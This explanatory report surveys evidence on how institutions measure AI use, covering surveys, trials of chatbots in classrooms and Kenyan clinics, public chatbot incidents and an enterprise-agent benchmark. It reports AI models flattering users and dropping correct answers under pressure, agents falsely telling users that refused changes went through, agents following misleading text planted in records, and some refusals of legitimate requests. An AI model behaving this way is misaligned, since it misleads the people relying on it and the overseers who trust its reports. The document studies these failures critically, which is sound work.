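In 2024–25, the Healthy Minds Study, an annual survey of US college students, asked whether they talked to chatbots about their mental health, a question CSU didn't ask its students. Neuroscience News' *Young People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support* describes an analysis of 675 students at two institutions, led by the psychologist Cindy Liu of Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston. About 18% of the students, or roughly 120 people, had used AI for mental health.

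Students with severe depression had about 2.5 times the odds of doing so, and those with moderate depression, severe anxiety or suicidal thoughts had about twice the odds. Doubling the odds slightly less than doubles the share. For example, if 15% of students without severe anxiety used AI this way, about 26% of those with it would. The students who bring these problems to a chatbot are therefore disproportionately the ones whom bad advice could hurt most.

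The strongest predictor was frequent use of AI in general, which raised the odds more than elevenfold. Part of this is true by definition, because the comparison group included students who never used AI. Still, the finding fits with the shared account of the three British students, who moved freely between essays and personal problems.

The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether chatbots made anyone better or worse. Liu worries that students may find AI appealing because it is always available and "offers unconditional validation". Her concern about sycophancy is reasonable, but it is her interpretation. The published results cover who used AI for mental health, not what the chatbots told them.

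### The missing questions

The table shows the main subjects on which each institution or research team published results. A dash means that there were none.

| Study | Use | Satisfaction | Time saved | Accuracy | Dependence | Harmful advice | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSU survey | Yes | Effects on learning and work | – | Trust and need to verify | – | – | – |
| Virginia Tech pilot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Written comments | Written comments | – | – |
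| Department for Business and Trade | Yes | Yes | Yes | Errors noticed, scored tasks | – | – | – |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ratings of meeting notes | Interviews | – | – |
| Healthy Minds analysis | Yes, including for mental health | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The time and satisfaction columns are full because Virginia Tech and the British departments mainly wanted to know whether the product was worth having. An empty column means that nobody looked, so it isn't evidence that the product is safe.

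Institutions could fairly easily add a survey question about harmful advice. People often find out that advice was wrong when they act on it, and an anonymous survey could ask what happened. The question would miss anyone who never found out, and a survey of 400 people would probably catch few serious cases, but one as large as CSU's could collect a useful number of them.

### Why people rarely report flattery

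Sycophancy is harder to ask about in a survey. People can report an invented reference when they can't find it, and they can report dependence because they notice how often they turn to the chatbot. But the student with the flawed lab report won't report flattery if she believes the praise. Reports of flattery therefore come mostly from people who saw through it, who are the least likely to be misled.

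Flattery can even improve survey results. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions called Copilot a "comfort blanket" and a "critical friend" that reassured them about their approach. Much of that reassurance may have been deserved, but a satisfaction score can't separate deserved reassurance from flattery, and neither could OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Experiments can avoid this problem by controlling how much the chatbot flatters people and measuring what they do next.

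Virginia Tech opened its survey on the day OpenAI finished rolling out that update. GPT-4o was the pilot's default model and handled 85% of the messages. Duckett and colleagues don't list flattery among the drawbacks, although they include complaints that only 4% of respondents made. The omission is weak evidence because OpenAI withdrew the update within days, it may never have reached the university's workspace, and participants had mostly used earlier versions.

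The same episode is also the best argument that users can notice sycophancy, because the public reaction to the update was strong enough that OpenAI started changing the model over a weekend. But that flattery was extreme, and people could compare the chatbot with how it had behaved the week before, which they couldn't do if it had always been a little too flattering.

Institutions could get somewhat better answers by asking about specific events. For example, they could ask survey respondents whether the chatbot had ever abandoned a correct answer because they disagreed, or whether it had pointed out a serious problem the last time they asked for feedback.

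CSU is well placed to try this. It is already repeating its survey, and researchers planned to preview the new findings at a conference in September, according to EDUCAUSE's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026). More than 50 other institutions have expressed interest in using San Diego State's questionnaire, so a question added there could reach many campuses. It might also lead to policy changes, as San Diego State's 2023 survey did. After students complained in that survey about inconsistent rules on AI, the faculty senate adopted guidelines and later required every syllabus to include a statement on AI use. James Frazee, the campus's vice president for information technology, told Piedmont Exedra that this would never have happened without the survey data.

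## Experiments on sycophancy and overreliance

Experiments can come much closer than surveys to showing what the same people would have thought if the chatbot had been more critical. Researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to no chatbot, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause. Many of these experiments last a few minutes and use paid volunteers, but some took place in schools and clinics, where the results mattered to the people involved.

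### What flattery does to people's judgment

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) begins by measuring how often AI models side with people who ask for personal advice. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four developers of openly available models. On average, the models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models told these writers that they weren't at fault in 51% of cases.

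The figures depend somewhat on how the researchers counted. Their score excludes replies that neither endorse nor reject the user's action, which left only 885 of 3,027 general advice questions for the typical model. But the results held up under broader definitions. The Reddit test could also detect only one kind of error, since a model that blamed everybody would have scored perfectly.

The team then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had blamed the narrator. Each read an AI reply that either sided with the narrator or agreed with the forum. On a seven-point scale, people who read the flattering reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right and were 1.45 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

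In the second experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The flattering version again made people surer that they were right, by 1.04 points, and less willing to make amends, by 0.49 points. It endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so a typical amount of flattery was enough to produce these effects.

People in both experiments rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. An institution that compares chatbots by user satisfaction could therefore prefer the more sycophantic one.

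Nobody could check who had been at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some people may have been right to feel vindicated. The researchers measured what people intended to do but didn't follow up to see whether they apologized. Both experiments compared one AI with another, so they can't show whether the flattering AI was worse than a loyal friend, who might also have taken the person's side.

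The flattering AI mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may explain part of the effect. Sparks (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students* that the researchers recommend teaching students to ask a chatbot explicitly for the other side's perspective. That seems sensible, but it depends on students suspecting there is another side worth hearing.

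The journal Science published the study in March 2026, when several of the developers already had newer models. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported large falls in sycophancy in some of these newer models, but their tests used different prompts and graders, so they don't show how far the 50% figure has fallen. The results of the two experiments on people should stay relevant for longer, because they measured how people respond to flattery, whichever model it comes from.

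### When a student suggests the wrong answer

Coursework questions, unlike most personal conflicts, often have a correct answer. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested what happens when a student mentions a possible answer while asking a question. Arvin gave five OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and three smaller versions of them) 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including history, mathematics and law.

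Each model got every question in five versions. One had no hint. In two others, the imaginary student asked "Is it" followed by a right or wrong answer. In the last two, the student wavered between a right and a wrong option or between two wrong ones. The model had to reply with a single letter.

The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, answered 68% of the questions correctly without a hint. Its accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by almost as much when the student mentioned the right one. GPT-4o's accuracy differed by about 8 points between the best and worst conditions. Hints affected the newer GPT-4.1 more than GPT-4o, so buying a later model doesn't guarantee less sycophancy.

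GPT-4.1-nano sometimes gave a student's guess far too much weight. Giving it a little weight wouldn't necessarily be flattery, since the guess could be useful evidence. But on one question, the model's probability for the correct answer fell from 64% with no hint to 1% when the student suggested a wrong answer. Its probability for the student's answer rose from 21% to 99%.

This kind of sycophancy hurts the students who most need correcting. A student who has nearly worked out the answer gets more accurate responses than one with a misconception, even if both have the same chatbot license. Which models students can access also matters. Arvin notes that OpenAI has sometimes used its smaller models for people without a subscription, and the University of California's fee covers only basic models.

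No students took part, however, and the models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't work through a problem first. Models that reason before they reply may follow wrong suggestions less often. A university could check this fairly cheaply by running the same test on its licensed models with questions from its own courses.

### Practice with a chatbot, exams without one

Even a chatbot that never flatters can hurt a student's learning by doing the work for her. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative trial of this effect, which involved nearly a thousand students in about 50 mathematics classes at a large high school in Turkey in fall 2023.

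Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced on their own, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had either a plain GPT-4 chatbot or a tutor based on the same model. The tutor had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer, and teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes. Both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades.

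The table shows average scores out of 100, using the researchers' estimates of each tool's effect.

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, though the data fit a loss of anywhere from about 3% to 30%. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it did no better on the exam than students who had only their books. The tutor's safeguards seem to have prevented the harm without improving learning.

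Students with the plain chatbot didn't think they had done worse or learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better. These misjudgments are a good reason to be careful with the California State survey, in which 64% of students thought AI had helped their learning.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had mainly used the plain chatbot as a crutch. The most common message to it was "What is the answer?" The chatbot gave correct answers only 51% of the time, so it could also have taught students the wrong methods, but the researchers found no significantly larger exam losses on topics where it made more logical errors. If they are right, a more accurate model wouldn't solve the problem.

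Later experiments support this. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for experiments on fractions and reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, participants worked for about ten minutes with GPT-5, which the researchers had given the correct solution to every problem. Participants then lost access without warning and had to solve three more problems alone.

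In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout, and they skipped more problems. But the researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the practice problems, and the AI let weak participants pass that check. They fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that performance drops is therefore stronger than the evidence that people give up more easily.

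In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. When they later worked on their own, they solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so some of this gap may reflect how much they cared about the task. Participants received the same payment no matter how many problems they solved, which probably encouraged shortcuts.

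Other studies have found that AI helps people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practiced mathematics with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by 1.85% without help. This doesn't really contradict the Turkish result, because these participants got written help with a problem, whereas the Turkish students could ask a chatbot to finish it for them. The comparison groups also differed, since the Turkish students without AI still had their books.

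Some studies disagree because they measure different things. *The evidence underneath* describes a 2026 trial with Minnesota law students in which revising with AI improved the work of students below the median. In Turkey, AI also narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the gap came back in the exam. An employer who only needs a good document may care about the Minnesota result, but a university also needs to care about the Turkish one.

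Most of these results come from older models, but that may matter less than expected. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning effects between model versions, between platforms, or between longer and shorter interventions. Microsoft sells AI to schools, but its *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) warns that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without guardrails.

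### MIT and "cognitive surrender"

A report dated August 13 from a committee of faculty, students and staff at MIT (2026) describes "early signals" that overreliance can weaken memory, critical thinking, confidence and mastery. It warns that getting the right answer from a chatbot "can also trigger" cognitive surrender, in which students turn to AI at the first hint of struggle. This wording is more cautious than the headline of The Star's September 2026 article on the report, *An MIT report warns AI is causing 'cognitive surrender'* (2026).

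The committee took the phrase "cognitive surrender" from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, but defines it differently. In the paper, it means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. A student can ask for help immediately and check it carefully, or struggle for an hour and then copy whatever the chatbot says. Asking immediately and copying without checking are separate habits, so evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

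Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). They used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and the task is to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. Many people answer 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five minutes.

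Participants consulted the AI on more than half of the trials, according to *The evidence underneath*. Their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. People who trusted AI more and were less inclined to analytical thinking were the most likely to follow its wrong answers.

The 15-point loss is good evidence of overreliance, because people with an AI did worse than they would have done alone. Consulting the AI could still be worthwhile overall. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the expected change in accuracy is 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) points, which is positive whenever *p* is above 37.5%. A current chatbot's accuracy on most coursework is well above that. But people didn't reliably recognize when the AI was wrong, and some of those errors could do much more harm than a missed puzzle.

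The puzzles also don't measure learning. The Turkish trial is more relevant to MIT's concern about mastery because it tested what students could do after losing access to the chatbot. It also found that students didn't notice how little they had learned, which supports MIT's warning about an "illusion of learning".

MIT's own evidence comes from five months of meetings, research and outreach, including surveys and listening sessions. The committee reports lower attendance at office hours, less participation in online discussions and, anecdotally, fewer study groups. It attributes these changes to AI, which is plausible, but it had no comparison group. Other universities could use attendance records to help test this explanation, for example by comparing courses that restrict AI with similar courses that don't.

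### A deployment built to produce evidence

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, studied its own AI much more thoroughly than most institutions do. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. In early 2025, Penda introduced AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes automatically during each visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red alert interrupts officers until they acknowledge it. They can still ignore the advice.

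Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in what Penda called shadow mode, recording alerts without showing them to anyone. This let Penda see how often officers corrected a problem without being warned.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits from this rollout. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which officers had AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group during the main study period.

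During the first weeks, officers in both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with at least one red alert unresolved, so the visible warnings were making little difference. Penda then made the tool faster, coached officers and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to about 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards. An institution that had switched the tool on without taking these steps might have concluded that it hardly worked.

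Over time, officers in the AI group also did better before seeing a visit's first alert. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall among officers in shadow mode. This looks like the opposite of what happened to the Turkish students, perhaps because AI Consult commented on an officer's own attempt, while the plain chatbot could replace the student's. But the AI did the scoring, so officers may partly have learned to write notes that it would rate well, and nobody tested them without the tool.

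There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Those physicians agreed with one another only moderately. They also saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompted officers to write longer ones, so some visits may have looked better without the care being better. The share of patients who said they weren't feeling better was 3.8% with AI and 4.3% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

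*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a separate randomized trial that studied patients directly. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed them for 14 days. Research assistants recruited the patients before their visits, and experts judged whether treatment had failed.

| | Rollout study | Randomized trial |
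|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 106 | 103 |
| Main measure | Errors visible in notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result with AI | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% of patients |
| Result without AI | Comparison group | 2.0% of patients |
| Encouragement to use it | Coaching, rankings | No added incentives |
| Median visit with and without AI | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 and 11 minutes |

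The trial found no significant difference in treatment failure. Officers without AI had a slightly lower raw failure rate, but after adjusting for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's. The adjusted result is still uncertain. It is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

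Both studies can be right. The trial also found better notes and more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. The error rates in the rollout study imply that physicians saw a treatment error in roughly half of all visits, while only about 2% of trial patients had a treatment failure. Most of what the physicians marked as errors evidently did no measurable harm within two weeks. Reducing these errors could still matter over a longer period, and the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit.

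Anecdotes alone would have made the tool look much better. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that an alert led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. In the rollout study's survey, every respondent who had the tool believed it had improved the quality of care. The story and the survey may both be accurate, but they can't show how often an alert helps a patient in this way or whether patients in general recover better.

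### When people rely on AI too little

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The experts considered 92% of the alerts at least mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The experts judged the officers' decisions unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and only 82 alerts fell short of "mostly safe and appropriate". So in at least 439 cases, an officer wrongly disregarded some or all of a good recommendation. Underreliance was the bigger problem here. A university or employer that only warns people not to trust AI could make underreliance worse.

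During the rollout study, staff filed 12 patient safety reports, two of which involved deaths. A young adult with chest pain saw an officer who had no access to AI Consult, which silently recorded several red alerts. An infant with low oxygen saw an officer who did have access, but the alerts weren't reliably visible at that point, and it's unclear whether the officer saw them. Reviewers thought that following the alerts might have prevented both deaths.

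They found no report in which the AI's advice had caused harm. That is encouraging, but harm that nobody noticed would not have been reported. The later trial also found no harm from the tool, though it was too small to rule out rare harms.

### What a trial inside an institution adds

In a laboratory task, Cheng and colleagues could change how much a chatbot flattered people while keeping most other things the same, which a university could hardly do with ordinary use. But laboratory participants have little at stake, and they use the AI because the researchers gave it to them. At Penda, one of the main questions turned out to be whether officers would pay attention to the tool at all.

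An institution also already records outcomes such as exam results or return visits to a clinic, and it can follow people for longer. None of the studies here lasted more than a few months, so they provide little evidence of how using a chatbot throughout a degree affects a student's skills.

But people in the same institution influence each other. One Penda officer noticed a "ripple effect on non users of AI" as colleagues' notes improved. A configuration error in the trial also briefly gave the tool to some officers who weren't supposed to have it. Such spillovers make the groups more alike and can hide a real effect.

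Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole classes instead of individual students, but they then need more students. Classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar results, so each extra student in a class adds less information than a student from a new class. To estimate the effective sample size, researchers usually divide the number of students by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the class size and *r* is the correlation between classmates' scores. With 1,000 students in 50 classes of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the trial is about as informative as one with 345 students assigned individually.

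A university would learn little by randomly giving ChatGPT Edu licenses to some students and not others, because the students without one could use the free version. In Turkey, a teacher and another staff member watched each session to make sure nobody opened other applications.

It would be more practical to give everyone the chatbot and vary how it behaves. A large course could give some sections a custom version that points out the most serious problem in a student's work before praising anything, and give the other sections the standard version. The instructor could then compare how much students improved their drafts and how they did on a supervised exam. Some might still use a personal account, but the university would at least know how often students used each version.

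Trials like this suit common problems, such as undeserved praise or handing over answers, but studying rare harms takes far more people. Agweyu and colleagues cite two other researchers, who estimated from simulations that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospitalizations would take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as the trial had. California State has enough users for a study of that size, but it would have to assign individuals or courses rather than whole campuses, because its 22 campuses are too few to compare.

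## Incidents and failure records from organizations

Harms too rare to appear in a trial usually come to light as individual incidents. A model-behavior incident is an event in which a model's output or action causes or nearly causes harm, whether or not any data leaks. Journalists, courts and auditors have documented several at organizations that deployed a chatbot, and a few engineers have published records of failures in their own live systems. These accounts show how a failure happened and how long it lasted, which surveys rarely do.

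### Bad advice to the public

In fall 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners check city rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud AI service. About six months later, reporters from The Markup and another news outlet, THE CITY, tested it. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot told businesses that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and refuse cash, and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. The reporters did not show that any business had followed this illegal advice.

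Offenhartz (2024) reported days later in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city had kept the chatbot online. The city added a notice telling people not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup (2024). In March 2025, it expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general. The chatbot stayed online until early 2026, almost two years after the first report. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings, and a member of his transition team had seen the press coverage.

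The city had logs throughout this period, and its technology office reviewed reports based on them. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) states that people asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 rated an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The office calculated negative feedback as about 2.25% of all responses, while the auditors calculated it as 71% of the people who gave feedback. Both figures are consistent with the same 50 ratings, but neither is an error rate, because someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to click thumbs-down.

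The office also claimed that more than 95% of answers were accurate, but the auditors got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025 when they divided by the number of questions people had asked. The office's report for that month recorded no inconsistent answers. Yet when the auditors asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer to the same question.

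The logs seem to have been most useful for finding questions that the chatbot wrongly refused. In one review, the office found that the chatbot had failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered. Refusals are easy to recognize in a log, but a reader has to know the law to notice a fluent answer that misstates it.

The case of the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa, from 2023, is older and ended much faster. The National Eating Disorders Association, a US nonprofit, was about to close its staffed helpline and was promoting Tessa as a resource. Michigan Public (2023) reported that researchers had designed the chatbot to help prevent eating disorders, but AI features added later caused it to give weight-loss advice. Critics quoted by CBS News said it recommended counting calories and aiming for a deficit of up to 1,000 a day.

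Sharon Maxwell, an activist who has had an eating disorder, tried the Tessa chatbot and made its advice public. The association at first dismissed her claims, then deleted that statement after the evidence supported her, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. Fortune (2023) reported that the association took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that the chatbot would replace its helpline staff. The association said the problem had come to its attention on a Monday night, which suggests that it hadn't found the problem in its own records. Tests of the original Tessa would have been little help because the product had changed since then, and a university has the same problem if its vendor can replace the model.

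In another case from several years ago, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively, although the airline had no such policy. The passenger took the dispute to a tribunal in British Columbia, which found Air Canada liable. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) argues that the underlying problem was that nothing checked the chatbot's answers against the airline's policies. Anyone skimming a log would probably have thought the conversation was good customer service.

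Bajaj uses the term "evaluation blindness" for a measurement that gives the same reading during a failure as when everything is fine. New York's accuracy reports are arguably a better example than the airline, because the city measured its chatbot regularly and still recorded no inconsistencies.

### Errors in finished documents

People outside an organization can test its public chatbot, but they can't see how its staff use AI at work and may see only the finished document.

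In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a 237-page review of the IT system that automates welfare penalties. The review cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the problems and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). A newspaper asked Deloitte about four of the references on August 22, seven weeks after the date on the report.

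Deloitte (2025) explained how the errors got in in a letter to the Finance Department, later released under freedom of information law. Staff had used a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze the system's code, with the client department's consent, but the faulty citations came from the final stage of the work. Staff gave AI tools a full list of sources and some draft citations, and had the tools complete the citations in the right style. They also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. The firm had trained its staff to check AI output against the sources, but their review caught only some of the errors.

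This is a fairly pure case of overreliance, because the staff already had the source list they needed to check the citations. A rule that covers only "important" uses of AI may not help much, since few people would think of formatting footnotes as risky.

Deloitte published a corrected version in early October. The client department told CFO Dive that the firm had refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. The Finance Department had learned of the errors from the media, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, an Australian Greens press release about a Senate hearing. Chat logs don't seem to have helped anyone discover the errors, but they may have helped Deloitte trace the cause, since its letter describes what staff had entered into the tools.

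The most recent of these cases, from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), is a warning about missing records, not a report of patient harm. VA clinicians can use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information and copy the output into patients' health records. In January 2026, three months after starting its review, the VA Office of Inspector General warned in *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. The VA's own guidance had described the technology as a possible danger to veterans' safety as early as July 2023.

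The VA Office of Inspector General followed in June with its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Of 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another, the inspectors classified 79 as clinical, most of them for drafting clinical notes. The VA was also piloting a separate tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes. It required testing and monitoring for that tool but not for the chat tools, which its AI leaders compared to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text.

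The inspectors then searched the VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. But the system had no category for AI, so reports of errors involving AI may not have mentioned it. Someone reporting a medication error, for example, would probably file it under medication and might not know that a chatbot had drafted the note that led to it. The VA also can't tell which health records contain AI-written text, so it can't check them for errors.

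The report cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a 1.5% hallucination rate. The study rated 44% of those hallucinations as serious enough that they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. These findings are a reason to look for errors at the VA, but they don't show how many occurred there. The VA has agreed to develop rules for clinical use, with a target date of April 2027, and plans to add an AI category to its safety reports.

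### What engineers record about live systems

Software teams often keep better records of failures than clinics or city offices because their systems already track every code change. WhatsApp's engineers use an internal AI system called WhatsCode to write and repair code. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 months of the system's use, during which engineers accepted more than 3,000 of its changes.

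The team sorts the WhatsCode failures it investigated into four categories: misunderstood context, subtle logic errors, unintended side effects and invented solutions. The paper gives no counts for each category, so the list is more useful for designing tests than for estimating risk. The team also found similar bug rates in AI-written and human-written code but doesn't publish either rate.

Mao and colleagues have much better numbers for WhatsCode because they counted the good changes as well as the bad ones, which lets them calculate a failure rate. WhatsCode generated 632 changes to remove an unsafe software library. Engineers accepted 252 as they were and another 312 after editing them, mostly for minor matters such as formatting or names. They abandoned the other 68, including 52 (about 8% of the total) with code they considered beyond saving.

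But the 8% counts only the faults that reviewers noticed. AI-written code can pass the basic checks and fail only under particular conditions once it is running. Some reviewers also approved AI changes as if they had no effect, even when the description made the effect clear. The team chose tasks that it thought AI could handle, so the results probably overstate somewhat how well the tool performs.

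*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) focuses on silent failures, in which no usable error signal reaches a person. Wu, an independent researcher, runs an AI agent system that produces regular digests and analyses. In an earlier study of the system, about 70% of silent failures were found only when a person read the output as an ordinary user would, while thousands of automated tests kept passing.

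Wu therefore built an automated observer to do some of this reading. It uses five fixed rules to check for signs of past failures, such as an error code in the middle of a news analysis. If a rule is triggered, a language model examines the text. The model's verdict counts only if it quotes evidence word for word from the text.

The observer then had ten silent failures of its own, including these five:

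| What went wrong | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| The observer scanned three disabled jobs while its daily log reported success | 5 days | An odd remark in its own report led a person to investigate |
| It read only the start of a healthy text and reported that the text was cut off | One report | A person checked the original |
| Its tests wrote invented failures into the live history | About 2 months | Wu examined the data before switching on its alerts |
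| It claimed that its verdicts were affecting quality scores when they weren't | 1 day | Code audit |
| It would have recorded success on a day when it failed to save its report | Not yet triggered | Code audit |

In normal operation, the observer caught none of the ten failures, although it supplied a clue in one case. Wu's first draft listed only eight. Wu found the other two by comparing the draft with the system's change history, so even someone deliberately trying to record every failure can undercount.

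The observer also could not have detected most of the system's earlier failures, because 16 of the 24 incidents produced no faulty text for it to read, such as when a program quietly stopped running. The observer raised no alerts during 12 days with alerts switched on. Wu declined to present this as a perfect record, because there may have been no failures to catch or the observer may have missed them. The study covers one person's system, and Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, judged the performance of the observer they had built. Still, few organizations publish such candid accounts of their own monitoring.

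### When an agent wrongly reports that it is done

An AI agent can fail silently in a simpler way, by saying it has made a change when it hasn't. In October 2026, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues tested 19 current models for this and other misconduct in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*. The models worked in simulated companies with copies of ten common business systems, including Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for support tickets and Slack for chat.

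Each model attempted 41 ordinary office tasks three times. Software between the model and the business systems let it read anything but blocked every change. In most tasks, the model received an explicit error message that the system had refused the request and changed nothing. Code then flagged suspicious runs, and a person read each one and made the final decision. If a model sent an update and announced it in the same step, before the error could arrive, the researchers didn't count the announcement as false.

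Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 contained a violation. The table shows how the researchers classified the violations, and the last column lists where evidence of each type might appear in a live system.

| Violation | Runs | Where it might show up later |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about an action or a record | 290 | A mismatch between the agent's message and the system's response or records |
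| Following misleading text planted in the records | 266 | A mismatch between the agent's answer and the authoritative record |
| Sending sensitive data to the wrong audience | 249 | The message itself |
| Making a promise that no record supports | 93 | The message, or a later complaint |
| Acting against a stated policy | 13 | A changed or deleted record |
| Refusing a legitimate request | 7 | The conversation |

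Most of the 290 false claims concerned changes that the system had refused. In one task, a user asked the agent to correct a patient's allergy information and tell the clinic that the record was up to date. The system refused the change, but in 10 of 57 runs the agent told the clinic that the correction had gone through.

Such an error would be hard to find afterwards. The refused correction leaves the old allergy entry with its original author, date and text, so an auditor who searches the database for bad edits won't find one. The entry looks like any other that never needed changing. The clinic also has less reason to look, because it believes somebody has fixed the problem.

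A content log wouldn't settle the matter either, because it would show a sensible request followed by a confident confirmation. The evidence is in the error message the business system sent to the agent, so a university that buys an agent would need a record of those responses as well as the chats. Sadon and colleagues recommend logging every such response outside the model and checking the business system after the agent reports that it has finished.

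Wu describes a similar failure in real use. For about five months, two automated jobs discarded the content they were supposed to save, reported that they had recorded it, and left 327 nearly empty notes. The notes made it possible to discover the fault, but Wu found it only because the answer to an unrelated question included a count of zero that should have been higher.

The benchmark is a stress test, so its figures don't predict how often agents make false claims at work. Agents made a false claim in about 13% of the answered runs, but the software had blocked every change, which a real company's systems would not do. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI flagged about 0.26% of GPT-5.4's replies for falsely claiming to have completed a task. A model has fewer chances to change anything in chat, so the rate for office agents could well be higher.

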